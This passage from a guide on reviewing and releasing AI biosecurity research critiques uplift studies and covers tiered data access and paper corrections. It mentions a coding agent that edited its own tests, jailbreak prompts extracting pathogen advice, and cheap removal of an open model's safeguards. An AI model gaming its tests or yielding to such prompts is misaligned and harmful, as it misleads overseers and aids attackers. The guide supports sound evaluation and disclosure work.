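1a3orn also blamed Open Philanthropy, a foundation that had funded almost all the criticised papers, for paying for research that would reach the same result whatever the facts were. Gopal and colleagues name it as their funder. Commenters replied that the foundation had also funded work arguing that AI was not an important contributor to biological risk, and that grantees generally chose their own projects. Either way, a reviewer could have noticed the missing control group without knowing who funded the research.

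### RAND's controlled study

In 2024, RAND published an early controlled test, *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*. Mouton, Lucas and Guest had 36 people play attackers in small teams. Some teams could use only the internet, and others also had one of two language models. All the teams had up to seven weeks and 80 hours per person to write a plan, compared with an hour in the MIT classroom.

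The study found no significant difference in how workable the plans were. Teams with one model scored slightly below the internet-only teams, and teams with the other scored slightly above. With so few teams, these differences could easily be due to chance.

RAND's design was much better for measuring uplift than those of the 2023 papers, but the study's result is weak evidence that the models were harmless. The study compared teams, so its 36 participants produced only about a dozen plans. Participants used public versions of the models, whose refusals hindered them, so the study tested the safeguards along with the models' abilities. A written plan also doesn't show whether anyone could carry it out.

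### The randomised laboratory trial

To test whether language models help novices with practical biology, researchers need a laboratory, harmless materials and a lot of time. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial so far. Between 26 June and 22 August 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience attended up to 39 four-hour sessions at a laboratory in Massachusetts. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 of them to use leading language models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone.

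The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and ran without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous exchanges. In the internet group, firewalls blocked chatbots and the AI summaries in search results. Only four people in that group later reported using AI for the study, and excluding them didn't change the conclusions.

Participants worked alone on five tasks that together represented the work of producing a virus. The researchers used harmless materials and designed the tasks so that they didn't connect. The instructions gave only the goal, and participants had to work out the method and pick the right supplies from a list that included irrelevant ones. The preregistered main outcome was completing a core sequence of three tasks.

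Participants knew whether they had a chatbot, but the people scoring their work did not. Two couriers collected samples marked with code names and mixed the two groups' samples before anyone assessed them. The analysts also wrote their plan and code before they learned who was in which group.

Four of the 77 people with language models (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with five of the 76 with the internet alone (6.6%). Chance could easily explain this difference. The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with language models cutting the success rate by about three-quarters or more than doubling it.

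The interval is wide because so few people succeeded. Hong and colleagues chose the size of the trial expecting success rates of about 19% without language models and 40% with them. At the rate they saw in the internet group, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. By the standard formula, a trial would need roughly 350 people in each group to have a 90% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%.

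After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in a statistical model, an analysis they label as post hoc. They estimated that a person with language models was about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. For the whole three-task sequence, the same model gave an estimate of 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35, so multiplying the 1.4 across the three tasks to get almost a threefold effect would overstate the estimate.

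Other results suggested a benefit. The group with language models had higher success rates in four of the five tasks, and more of its members reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. On one task, 68.8% of this group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group, and its successful members finished about six days sooner.

A reviewer should still ask for more careful wording about that task. In the discussion section, the researchers state that language models improved performance on it, but the difference in success rates among all participants narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (P = 0.059). The difference was significant only among people who had attended at least 35 sessions. The researchers tested four tasks separately without adjusting for the number of tests. If the tests were independent and AI had no effect, there would be about a 19% chance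 that at least one of the four would be significant. The faster completion supports the claim, but "probably improved" would be more accurate.

The table compares the four studies.

| | MIT classroom, 2023 | MIT hackathon, 2023 | RAND, 2024 | Laboratory trial, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internet-only group | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| People | Three groups of three or four | 17 | 36, in teams | 153 |
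| Time per person | 1 hour | 1 to 3 hours | Up to 80 hours | Up to 156 hours |
| Laboratory work | None | None | None | Yes, with harmless materials |
| Result | Chatbots gave relevant guidance | Altered model cooperated and ordinary one mostly refused | No significant difference between plans | No significant difference in completing the core sequence |

### Why the trial shows neither safety nor danger for later models

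The trial doesn't establish whether chatbots help novices, even for the models it tested, because its data fit both a large benefit and a modest handicap. An AI company might still cite the 5.2% and 6.6% as proof that chatbots don't help, and a campaigner might cite the 1.4 as proof that they do.

It supports them even less for later models. Most participants used models such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 during the trial, and companies have since released much more capable ones. The models often gave wrong answers on one task that required detailed analysis, and a newer model that made fewer such mistakes could produce a different result. Users may also get better at working with the models. Four in ten people in the language-model group never uploaded a picture for the model to examine, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

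A stronger model won't necessarily produce much more uplift. People who used the models more didn't do noticeably better on the one task where the researchers could check, and some of the difficulty was in manual skills, which a better written answer may not teach. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found that novices with language models were about four times as accurate as a control group on computer-based biology tasks. The laboratory trial found nothing close to that, so high scores on such tasks can't substitute for laboratory results.

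The trial also left out much of what an attacker would have to do. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some tasks, and never asked anyone to join the steps into a single project. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as an estimate of the worst case. The trial included no experienced biologists, who might gain more from a model because they can tell when it is wrong.

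Mid-2025 models produced no detectable increase in novices' completion of the core sequence, but the trial was too small to rule out a substantial increase. Policymakers would need a new trial to learn the effect of a 2026 model.

### Who paid for the trial

Grants came from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by leading AI companies, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, and Sentinel Bio, which also sponsored a track at April's hackathon. The funding statement is better than most because it explains that funders were consulted on parts of the design but had no authority over it or over how the researchers ran the trial.

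The two funders, the Frontier Model Forum and Sentinel Bio, each had a representative on the advisory board, which assessed the ethical risks of publishing and authorised publication. The acknowledgements list ten board members, so the funders' representatives couldn't have outvoted the rest. But the paper doesn't explain whether the board decided by majority, whether one member could block publication, or whether the funders' representatives took part in the decision, though two sentences would have been enough to do so.

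The paper declares no competing interests, although its acknowledgements thank staff at six AI companies for help with design and operations. This isn't evidence that anyone distorted the results. It is unclear which result the companies would prefer, since they want their models to be both useful to biologists and safe to release. The public plan and blinded scoring also left little room to change the main result. Sponsors could have had more influence over the choice of tasks and participants, so the authors should say what the funders and companies suggested.

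### What a weekend team can show

A sprint team can't repeat this trial. Participants attended 37 sessions on average, which comes to more than 22,000 hours in the laboratory. At $20 an hour, their pay alone would exceed $450,000.

But a team can do a careful demonstration, because one confirmed case of a model giving a dangerous answer that its safeguards should have stopped is enough to prove that they can fail. Besides keeping the usual records of model versions and failed attempts, the team should have a qualified biologist confirm privately that the answer is correct. The paper can then say that the safeguards failed in this case, but it can't claim uplift without a comparison group or estimate how often the safeguards fail without a larger sample.

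The hackathon paper would have been stronger in this form. Its experiment supported a short report that people could cheaply remove one open model's safeguards. The argument about future models and insurance could have gone into a separate essay, where readers would have judged it as an argument.

A team could instead run a small pilot on a harmless task, with one group using only the internet. Pilots help later researchers plan. The laboratory trial lost much of its statistical power because the estimates of how many people would succeed were wrong. Twenty people are too few to estimate a low success rate, though. If the true rate is 6.6%, there is about a one in four chance that none of the 20 will succeed.

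### Who should review such work

Reviewing a paper on biological uplift takes at least three kinds of expertise. A machine-learning conference can easily send such a paper to three reviewers whose expertise is all in language models. They may write good comments on the choice of prompts but fail to notice that a laboratory task has little to do with the real obstacle.

A biologist who has done similar laboratory work should judge whether the task is realistic and the definition of success makes sense. In the laboratory trial, the researchers lowered the pass mark for one core task to a fifth of its original level because they had given participants too little material to reach the original mark. They made the change after the trial but before learning who was in which group, which protects against favouring one group. But only someone who knows the work can say whether people who met the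 new mark had shown the skill being tested.

A specialist in experimental design should compare the paper with the registered plan and ask about every change. The same trial, for example, replaced its original statistical test with one better suited to small counts, again before unblinding, and explained why. This reviewer should also check the group sizes, how the study handled dropouts, and whether the abstract leads with the planned outcome or a more exciting one. Clinical trial statisticians make these checks routinely and don't need to know anything about AI to make them here.

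A security reviewer should ask who the imagined attacker is and whether the participants resemble that attacker. Undergraduates with eight weeks of access to a stocked laboratory are a poor model for a lone amateur and a worse one for a trained group. The reviewer can also check the draft for hazardous details, but decisions about what to withhold belong in the separate process described earlier. Otherwise, a reviewer who dislikes a paper's conclusion could call it dangerous instead of arguing with it.

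One person may cover two of these roles. If a sprint team can find only one outside reviewer for an uplift claim, the study design specialist is probably the best choice, because good biology can't make up for a missing comparison group. For a demonstration that a safeguard failed, the biologist matters more, because the claim depends on whether the model's answer was correct.

### What a confidential panel can certify

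Gopal and colleagues withheld their detailed chat logs and redacted the key information from their checklist, which was responsible but left readers unable to check the scoring. In the discussion of 1a3orn's post, an employee of SecureBio, where several of the researchers worked, wrote that people who study biological risk often have evidence that they think is too dangerous to share. The employee admitted that someone who has misread a secret example is still wrong. 1a3orn replied that organisations that use secret evidence to argue for new laws should invite informed critics to work with them, and pay them for it.

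Vishwarupe and colleagues propose a more formal way to do this, using a confidential panel for NeurIPS papers whose materials can't be public, alongside the claim inventory described earlier. The panel would have five to seven members, and any claim about biological uplift would need the full panel. A single expert could sign off on less hazardous material.

Panel members would examine the prompts, scoring rules and results on a secure system run by a host such as a government AI safety institute. They couldn't keep copies, and the system would log their access. The host would know who wrote the paper, but the panel would not. Members would have to step aside if they had written a paper with the authors in the past five years, had received money from the authors' organisation in the past two, or had close family there.

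These rules would miss some ties in a field this small. The laboratory trial's acknowledgements list people at SecureBio, RAND and several AI companies who helped with its design or operations. None of them is a co-author, but many would be obvious candidates for a panel. The rules should cover anyone who helped plan the study.

The proposal also doesn't require a biologist. It describes the academic members as researchers in machine learning, AI safety or measurement theory. Vishwarupe and colleagues would send biological claims to a host with the relevant specialists, which may solve the problem in practice, but guaranteeing a seat for a biologist would be safer.

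After its review, the panel would publish a statement of 200 to 500 words with the paper. For the hypothetical paper on weapons described earlier, the panel finds the main claim adequately supported within its stated scope and adds three caveats. One is that the AI judge disagreed with most human judges on about 8% of a 200-prompt sample. The paper's own scope statement doesn't mention this disagreement.

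A panel can therefore certify that the hidden materials exist, that the scoring follows the stated rules, and that the results support the sentence in the abstract. Vishwarupe and colleagues say clearly that it would not certify a model as safe. Readers would still have to trust that the authors handed over every run and recorded the results honestly, since the panel would see only files and not the experiment itself. They would also have to trust the panel's skill. Because members would sign by role and not by name, the statement should at least list their fields, so that readers can see whether a biologist took part.

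The panel is only a proposal, and its pilot would review at most five papers a year, each requiring 40 to 60 hours of members' time. A sprint team can set up a smaller version by asking the three kinds of reviewer to read the sensitive material under an agreement and sign a short public statement of what they checked.

Missing data can be a bigger obstacle to checking a paper than secrecy. A panel that read the chat logs from the 2023 hackathon could have confirmed how close the most successful participant came, but not any uplift over the internet, because nobody had collected results from people without a chatbot.

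## Releasing sensitive results in part or to vetted readers

A confidential panel can check a team's hidden material once, but other researchers may need that material to repeat the work or build on it. When part of a project is judged too dangerous to publish, the team still has options between releasing everything and nothing. Data archives faced this problem earlier. Marcotte, Rush and Ogden-Schuette (2023), in *Tiered Access to Research Data for Secondary Analysis*, wrote that research data now vary so much in risk that archives need more levels of access than "public" and "restricted".

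### Four levels of release

Navaie describes four levels, and a team can use different ones for different files.

| Level | What the team shares | What a reader can verify | Cost | Usual way it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Code, data as far as the law allows, the test procedure and the overall results | Everything, including whether the result repeats | A few hours of tidying | Somebody finds a harmful use after copies have spread |
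| Public with redactions | The same, without dangerous prompts, model weights or attack details, plus the reason for the cuts | The arithmetic and the reasoning, but not the missing cases | Several hours, and an outsider's time to test the cuts | Readers rebuild the missing part from what is left |
| Controlled access | A public summary, with the sensitive files going to vetted people who accept the terms | Little directly, but vetted readers can repeat the work and report back | Agreements, secure storage and years of answering requests | Requests go unanswered, or a recipient leaks the files |
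| Delayed release | A notice that the files exist and why the team is holding them, then the files once the danger has fallen | Almost nothing until the release | Little at first | The date passes and nobody acts |

Suppose the invented team tried 200 prompts for getting hazardous advice about pathogens out of a widely used chatbot, and 30 worked. If it publishes the counts, topics and scoring rule but removes the prompts, readers can check the arithmetic behind the 15% success rate, but not whether the 30 answers were actually dangerous or whether the prompts were 30 versions of one trick. A vetted biologist with the files could probably settle both questions in a day or two. Publishing one sentence with the biologist's own count would then help readers more than another page of description from the team.

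Redactions often fail for mundane reasons. A black box over a line in a PDF may leave the text in the file, and a code repository keeps deleted files in its history. Someone outside the team should try to recover the missing parts from the exact files the public will get.

Delaying release can make a result impossible to check. If the team withholds its prompts until the developer has fixed the chatbot, the faulty version may no longer be available when others can try them. The team should therefore ask a vetted outsider to rerun the test before the fix. It should also name the person responsible for the eventual release, because the members of a weekend team may have lost touch a year later.

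A team that withholds a file can still commit itself to the contents by publishing the file's hash. A hash is a short string of characters that a program calculates from the file, and changing even one letter of the file gives a different string. When the team releases the file, readers can recalculate the hash and confirm that nobody has changed the contents. Navaie includes lists of hashes among the proposed measures against gaming. If outsiders could guess the contents, as with a short list of hospital names, the team should add random text to the file before hashing it, so that people can't test their guesses against the hash.

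Navaie applies the same four levels to commercial secrets, and compares AI developers with drug companies, which publish trial protocols and data on side effects but not how they make the drug. The comparison is fair, but the notice should state whether material is withheld because it is dangerous or because it is commercially valuable. A reader might accept withholding a prompt because it is too dangerous to print, but object to withholding it to protect a company's market position.

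### Starting closed or starting open

Apollo Research starts every new project at its most restricted level, and anyone who wants to share it more widely has to justify doing so. Apollo calls this differential publishing. It shares each project as widely as its estimate of the benefits and risks allows, limits sensitive information to as few people as practical, and redacts what it publishes.

RAND's biosecurity centre and Navaie both start closer to openness. The centre's *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* leaves low-risk projects unrestricted, and Navaie's signed form puts the burden on whoever wants to withhold something.

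Whether projects start open or closed matters most when reviewers make mistakes. Suppose an organisation has 100 projects, three of them hazardous, and its reviewers miss one in ten of the projects that should be moved from the default level. If projects start closed, about ten harmless papers stay private. If they start open, an average of 0.3 hazardous papers get out. Starting closed is then the better rule if one leak does more harm than withholding about 32 harmless papers. This is plausible in biosecurity, but less so for a paper on a chatbot fault that the developer can fix in a week.

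Starting closed is also a problem for an evaluator whose clients are AI companies, because a client might be pleased if an unflattering report stayed at the most restricted level, where outsiders wouldn't know it existed. Apollo could reduce this worry by publishing the number of projects at each level and how long each has been there.

### Publishing the Paraphrase study

The best-documented recent case of partial release is the Paraphrase study, which a team led by Microsoft published in *Science* in October 2025. In 2023, while preparing a case study for a workshop on AI and biosecurity, the researchers found a weakness in the software that DNA manufacturers use to screen orders. The Tech (2025), MIT's student newspaper, reports that the biosecurity lead of the US National Security Council came to the workshop in October 2023 and advised the researchers not to distribute their paper.

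In an account published by Microsoft, its chief scientific officer, Eric Horvitz, who worked on the study, says the researchers treated the weakness as a "zero-day", a security flaw that attackers could use before anyone has a fix. They warned synthesis companies, biosecurity organisations and policymakers, and worked with them confidentially for ten months on fixes and ways to test the software. Horvitz writes in *The Paraphrase Project* that four synthesis companies helped with the tests and fixes.

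The warning easily reached the people who needed it because some of them were on the team. Microsoft lists contributors from two DNA manufacturers, Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies, and from RTX BBN, which makes screening software. The paper appeared about two years after the project began, when Microsoft says the fixes were already in wide use. By comparison, security researchers who find a flaw in ordinary software often give the maker about 90 days to fix it before publishing.

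The researchers then had to decide how much to publish. They consulted government agencies, international biosecurity organisations and policy experts. Some wanted everything public so that other scientists could reproduce the work, and others wanted restraint. The researchers compromised by publishing the paper and placing the sensitive data and code with the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit.

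A researcher who wants the files tells IBBIS who they are, where they work and what they plan to do. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews the request, and successful applicants sign an agreement that includes non-disclosure terms. IBBIS holds the material in several tiers, from low-risk summaries to the most sensitive software, so an applicant who needs only a summary doesn't have to receive the code. IBBIS can also release material once the danger has fallen, and another trusted organisation is to take over if IBBIS closes. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to run the scheme permanently.

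*Science* accepted these terms. Microsoft believes this was the first time a leading journal had formally endorsed tiered access to manage an information hazard. This arrangement is better than a vague promise of "data on request", because requests go to a funded organisation instead of an author who may have changed jobs.

The arrangement still leaves a conflict of interest. One of the study's authors works at IBBIS, and Microsoft paid for the scheme, so an organisation with ties to the paper controls access to any evidence against it. A committee of outside experts reduces the problem, and IBBIS could reduce it further by publishing the number of requests and refusals. A badly drafted non-disclosure clause in the access agreement could also stop a replicator from reporting that the result didn't repeat, so the agreement should always allow the replicator to publish a verdict.

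Most small teams couldn't pay for an endowment or keep a project quiet for two years. But they can still warn the people who can fix a weakness, wait for the fixes, and only then publish, as the researchers did here.

### Weaknesses that many tools share

Screening tools for DNA orders don't fit well into the pattern of coordinated disclosure for ordinary software flaws, which usually involves one finder and one company. The finder reports the flaw, the company repairs its code, customers install the update, and the finder publishes.

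At CyberBio26, Tessa Alexanian, Jake Beal and Rassin Lababidi of IBBIS and RTX BBN presented the work of the SBRC, a consortium dating from 2024 whose members maintain a shared definition of the "sequences of concern" that screening tools should catch. According to their abstract, when one of these tools has a weakness of the kind researchers most often study, other tools are likely to have it too. These weaknesses often come from changes in biological knowledge or flaws in public databases rather than a programmer's mistake in one product.

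This makes every stage of disclosure harder. The finder has to warn several organisations at once, some of them competitors, and each one adds a chance of a leak. If ten organisations each have an independent 3% chance of leaking, the chance that at least one does is about 26%. A manufacturer can't protect itself by switching to a rival tool with the same weakness. The first toolmaker to announce a fix may alert attackers to the problem in all the other tools. Even if nine of ten manufacturers have installed the fix, an attacker can still order from the tenth.

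A fix may also depend on people outside the group. If the cause is an error in a public database, the toolmakers can work around it, but only the database's curators can correct it. A new biological discovery can also make a tool that worked well last year inadequate, even if its code hasn't changed.

SBRC members have coordinated responses to several possible weaknesses, including the one in the Paraphrase study and one from a study led by Ben-Gurion University. They have written data-sharing agreements based on standard cybersecurity practice and are setting up a permanent working group for toolmakers and the researchers who test the tools. The group would be especially useful to students, who are unlikely to know whom to warn.

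A team that thinks it has found a weakness shared by several tools should leave the details out of its first message. It can name the kind of tool, explain in a sentence why the problem may affect others, and ask who should receive the details and how to send them securely. The team should also agree on a date to review progress. An automatic publication date works well when a single company ignores a warning, but with ten toolmakers it would expose the customers of whichever is slowest to fix the problem.

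Navaie's version of delayed release requires a public notice at the start, while the Paraphrase researchers kept the whole project confidential. A notice can reveal too much, as can an entry in the public log of restrictions, so a team that finds a weakness in many tools should wait to publish one until the toolmakers agree on the wording.

### Security levels for biological data

Some researchers worry that AI models can learn dangerous abilities from certain data about viruses, even if no single record looks dangerous to a human reader. They want to decide who can access such data before anyone collects it. *Biological data governance in an age of AI*, published in *Science* on 5 February 2026 and listed on the Center for Health Security's *AIxBio* page, proposes this approach. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026), a workshop paper by several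 of the same researchers, describes the access levels in detail.

| Biosecurity data level | Kind of data | Proposed access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nearly all biological data | Open |
| 1 | Data on the general make-up of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed access, with logs and limits on bulk downloads |
| 2 | Data on how viruses with pandemic potential in animals behave, such as which species they infect | Users prove their identity and credentials |
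| 3 | Data on how viruses that may infect humans spread, cause disease or resist treatment | Users get approval for their project and work in a secure system |
| 4 | Data on changes that make potential pandemic viruses more dangerous to humans | Users pass screening in advance and work under the closest monitoring |

The secure system for the top levels is a trusted research environment. Researchers run their code inside it instead of downloading the data, and staff check the results before releasing them. Health researchers already work this way with patient records, for example through OpenSAFELY in England. For AI training, the system would also need a lot of computing power.

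Under the proposal, the lead researcher would classify the data before collecting them, ideally with a simple tool. A local or regional committee would check the classification by a guaranteed deadline, and a new national board would review the most worrying experiments. Researchers could appeal to an independent body. By the time they wrote the paper, they would know which data they could post, which had to go to a controlled host, and what to tell readers about getting access. The rules would also cover scientists without government funding.

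The levels are only a proposal and would apply to newly created data, so a sprint team that analyses an existing public dataset would have nothing to classify. A team that works entirely on computers could still create restricted data, because level 1 includes software-predicted structures of virus proteins.

Bloomfield and colleagues criticise earlier US policies on dual-use research for asking scientists what they can "reasonably anticipate", which they consider too vague, but their own definitions of levels 1 to 4 all use the same phrase. They expect the new board to replace it with objective rules about virus families, types of data and quantities. Until then, two careful researchers could put the same dataset at different levels.

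It is also uncertain how much the levels would achieve. Bloomfield and colleagues cite EvolutionaryScale's protein model and another model, both of which did worse on virus tasks without virus data. But the review *Responsible AI in biotechnology* reports that people have retrained open models on data the developers had left out, and that some experts doubt leaving out pathogen data would do much to limit dangerous abilities. Bloomfield and colleagues accept that they would have to revise the levels if models can learn the same things from less sensitive data.

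*Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) compares the data levels with a January 2026 report from NTI, which recommends setting access to each biological AI tool according to its risk. Data and tool restrictions would work best together, because restricting a dataset achieves little if anyone can download a model trained on it.

### Who gets in

The main objection to controlled access is that it favours well-connected researchers. IBBIS asks applicants for their affiliation. *Know your scientist*, a proposal to control access to biological AI tools with identity checks like those banks use, relies on research institutions to vouch for their staff. A professor at a famous university can easily meet these conditions. An independent researcher on a hackathon team may have nobody to vouch for them, and a scientist at a little-known university abroad may wait longer for an answer.

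Experience with human genetic data gives the objection some support. Bloomfield and colleagues, who favour controls, report that the US National Institutes of Health's committees can take months to consider a request, that scientists have found some decisions arbitrary or aimed at unpopular lines of research, and that appeals are difficult or impossible. Critics quoted in *Responsible AI in biotechnology* also fear that restrictions on pathogen data would harm international collaboration, and the World Health Organization considers sharing such data crucial to detecting and responding to epidemics. The National Academies' *Seeking Security* (2004) records an earlier workshop where scientists debated whether people should have to register before using genome databases.

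Defenders reply that the restrictions would be narrow. Almost all biological data would stay at level 0, and Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the limits on data about any pathogen causing a serious outbreak. This exemption would have to work within days, since early data are most useful before officials know how serious an outbreak is. Bloomfield and colleagues would also guarantee quick decisions and appeals. They would have Congress pay to set up a secure platform that small laboratories could use, though users might pay fees to keep it running.

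*Know your scientist* claims that its checks should cause legitimate researchers little trouble. This is probably true for researchers with an institution behind them, but the objection is about those without one.

Another reply is that outsiders could gain more from controls than they lose. *Aligning innovation and security in AI-enabled biotechnology* notes that accurate, well-organised biological datasets are hard to build, and a shared secure platform could offer small laboratories data they couldn't collect themselves. Bloomfield and colleagues add that developers would have less reason to keep their models closed if the most dangerous data were under control.

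These replies answer the objection only if somebody pays for the platform and sets up the appeals, which hasn't happened yet. Until then, a host can make access fairer with cheap measures. It can accept a reference from a named researcher or event organiser in place of an affiliation, answer within four weeks, give reasons for refusals, and publish its refusal rates for applicants with and without an institution. If it can't vet someone, it can offer to run their code on the data and return the results after checking them.

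### Choosing a release for a small project

Before looking for a host, a team should ask who, if anyone, needs the restricted files. If only one developer needs them, the team can send them to that developer securely without setting up an access scheme. If replicators need them too, the team can ask the event's organisers, a mentor's university, or a biosecurity organisation that already runs controlled access. Any of these may refuse. IBBIS has an endowment for the Paraphrase material, but that doesn't oblige it to take files from a weekend project.

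A team that can't find a host shouldn't run its own scheme from a personal cloud folder. Five requests a year at three hours each would take 75 hours over five years, and the members would be vetting strangers without training. It is safer to limit the paper's claim to what the public evidence supports and keep the files offline.

| Situation | What to publish now | What to do with the rest |
|---|---|---|
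| Nothing in the project would help someone do harm | Everything | Nothing to withhold |
| The team can't judge how serious the hazard is | Nothing yet | Keep it private and ask a specialist, with a date for the answer |
| The main claim stands without the dangerous detail | The paper with redactions and the reason for them | Store the detail offline, publish its hash and set a review date |
| Readers can't check the claim without the detail, and an institution will host it | A summary, the terms of access and the host's contact details | Give the files to the host, and ask one vetted outsider to repeat the main result |
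| One company's product has an unfixed weakness | Nothing that would help someone find the weakness | Tell the company, agree a publication date, and have an outsider rerun the test before the fix |
| Many tools may share the weakness | Nothing until the toolmakers agree on a notice | Contact a coordinating group such as the SBRC without details, then send them by a secure route |
| Nothing useful remains after redaction | Nothing, or a short note on the general problem if a specialist agrees | Send the finding to the people who can act on it |
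| The material is sensitive and no institution will host it | A redacted paper with a weaker claim, stating that outsiders can't get the files | Keep one encrypted copy offline with a named person, delete the others, and set a date to find a host or destroy it. If a specialist considers the material too dangerous to keep, destroy it now |

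## Correcting a paper after release

Even a team that chooses carefully what to release will sometimes release a mistake. Readers can cope with a mistake if they know which version of the paper they have and where to look for a newer one. The team has to include this information in the first release, because it can't change the copies that people have already downloaded.

### What to print on the first page

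The first page should state what kind of paper it is, its version number, the date and exact models tested, where to report errors, and when the team will issue a correction. For the invented experiment in which a coding agent edited its tests, it might read:

> This is version 1.0 of our sprint report, posted on 27 April 2026. Three event judges scored it. Nobody outside the team has rerun the code. On 25 and 26 April, we tested the 14 April release of one agent. Readers can report errors to the address below, which two of us will check until April 2027. If a mistake changes a number in the abstract or overturns a conclusion, we will post a new version within two weeks, with the old and new figures side by side at the top. We will list smaller changes on the last page.

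The address shouldn't be a student account that closes at graduation.

A label such as "workshop paper" or "peer reviewed" should name the venue and the version its reviewers saw, since a paper accepted as version 1 may gain an experiment in version 3 that no reviewer has read. According to Vishwarupe and colleagues, the Association for Computing Machinery awards more specific badges, which distinguish between available research materials, reviewed materials, and validated results. A sprint team can't award itself a badge, but it can state which of these descriptions applies.

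Version numbers should distinguish corrections from new work. The LessWrong post *Every benchmark is broken* suggests that benchmark designers should issue small releases, as software developers do, such as a version 2.1 that only fixes faults in 2.0. A paper can use the same system, with 1.1 for a version that corrects a number and 2.0 for one that adds an experiment. arXiv numbers versions automatically as v1, v2 and so on, but authors can describe each version in the comments field, according to its help page *Submission Version Availability*.

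### METR's correction of March 2026

METR, the evaluator described earlier, publishes widely quoted estimates of AI models' "time horizons". A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task at which METR predicts that it will succeed half the time, with length measured by how long a skilled person would take. METR gives each model about 230 tasks and fits a curve to the results:

p = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^β)

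Here p is the predicted chance of success, t is the task's length, h is the 50% time horizon, and β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

METR should have used the values of h and β that best fit the data. *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (METR, 2026) explains that METR's software also penalized large values of β, which made every curve slightly too shallow. The strongest models succeed at most of the tasks, so little data shows where their curves fall to 50%. A shallower curve that fits the same successes on short tasks reaches 50% at a longer task length, so the estimated horizon is too long. Removing the penalty cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and changed those of earlier models less.

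METR made the fix on 3 March and recorded it in the dated update log of *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it keeps its current estimates. In the entry, METR mentioned a "regularization mistake" but not its size or direction. METR published the full explanation on 20 March, with a chart of every model's estimate before and after the fix.

The explanation is unusually good because METR also listed what else could be wrong. Other reasonable curves would lower recent 50% horizons by up to 35%. The choice of tasks matters more, often changing the estimate by a factor of two in either direction. For Claude Opus 4.6, leaving out the publicly available tasks cuts the estimate from just under 12 hours to a little over seven hours. The mistake was therefore small compared with the uncertainty METR had already reported.

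Correcting a software error matters for comparisons between models. Suppose the old software gave one model a time horizon of 300 minutes when the correct figure was 250, and a newer model gets 300 from the corrected software. A reader who takes the first figure from an old copy of the paper will see no progress, although the real gain was 20%. The long-term trend hardly changes, because at the 131-day doubling time METR estimated in January, a 20% cut in a model's time horizon equals about six weeks of progress.

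That estimate came from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which used a new version of the test with 228 tasks instead of 170. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, and one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. METR printed the old and new estimates side by side, and readers can still view versions 1.0 and 1.1 separately. These changes were larger than the March correction, but most came from using different tasks, so they don't mean the old figures were miscalculated.

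Readers can miss even a well-labelled update. One LessWrong user had only just found out about the January version when they posted *METR have released Time Horizons 1.1*, and thought other AI news had overshadowed it. A small team should therefore email a correction to everyone known to have used the result.

### Epoch AI's revision of FrontierMath

METR could recalculate its estimates from saved results, but Epoch AI had to correct the FrontierMath benchmark itself. *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024), published when the benchmark launched, reported that second reviews of a random sample had found errors in about 1 in 20 problems. Epoch AI gave a contact address, paid people for finding errors, and put a date in each version's name. Its later article, *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, counted known uncorrected errors in 2% of problems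 and cautiously assumed an error rate of 10%.

The actual error rate was much higher. On 11 May 2026, Epoch posted a warning on the benchmark's page, *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. An AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and Epoch believed most of the flags were right. It promised to publish corrected scores after human review.

Version 2 followed on 12 June. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones. Together these are 42% of the original 350, roughly eight times the error rate in the launch announcement. The benchmark had grown in the meantime, so the two rates cover different sets of problems, but the gap is a reason not to trust a low error rate just because experts have read a sample.

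Epoch announced the revision in its newsletter, *The Epoch Brief* (2026), and reported that all models' scores rose while their rankings stayed similar. If correct answers to every flawed problem were marked wrong, a mathematician who solved every problem would have scored only 58% on the old version.

Old and new scores are therefore not comparable. OpenAI's 25% for o3 in December 2024 came from an early version, while Claude Fable 5's 87% on the three easier tiers came from version 2, so the difference reflects the repairs as well as the progress. Epoch added "v2" to the name and kept a link to version 1. It also calculated new scores for a selection of notable older models, according to the news aggregator Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. A model that its developer has withdrawn may be impossible to retest. In January, METR re-estimated only 14 of 33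 models, partly because some were no longer publicly available.

Epoch's early warning is a good example to follow when a repair will take weeks. Because of it, someone writing a briefing in May could leave the scores out or mark them as doubtful.

### Corrections, updates, withdrawals and retractions

A correction fixes an error in the paper. An update adds results for a newer model, and the old results still hold for the old one. A withdrawal means that the authors no longer stand behind the paper. A retraction means that a journal or conference has taken back its endorsement, usually because the findings are unreliable or somebody behaved dishonestly. A paper that exists only as a preprint has no such endorsement, so authors who say they have "retracted" one usually mean that they have withdrawn it.

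| Change | arXiv | OpenReview, which many AI conferences use for reviewing | Forums such as LessWrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction | Authors post a replacement, and the old version stays readable | The venue decides whether authors can still edit the paper | The author edits the post and should date the change |
| Update for a newer model | A new version, or a separate paper if the results are mostly new | Usually a new submission | A new post, with links in both directions |
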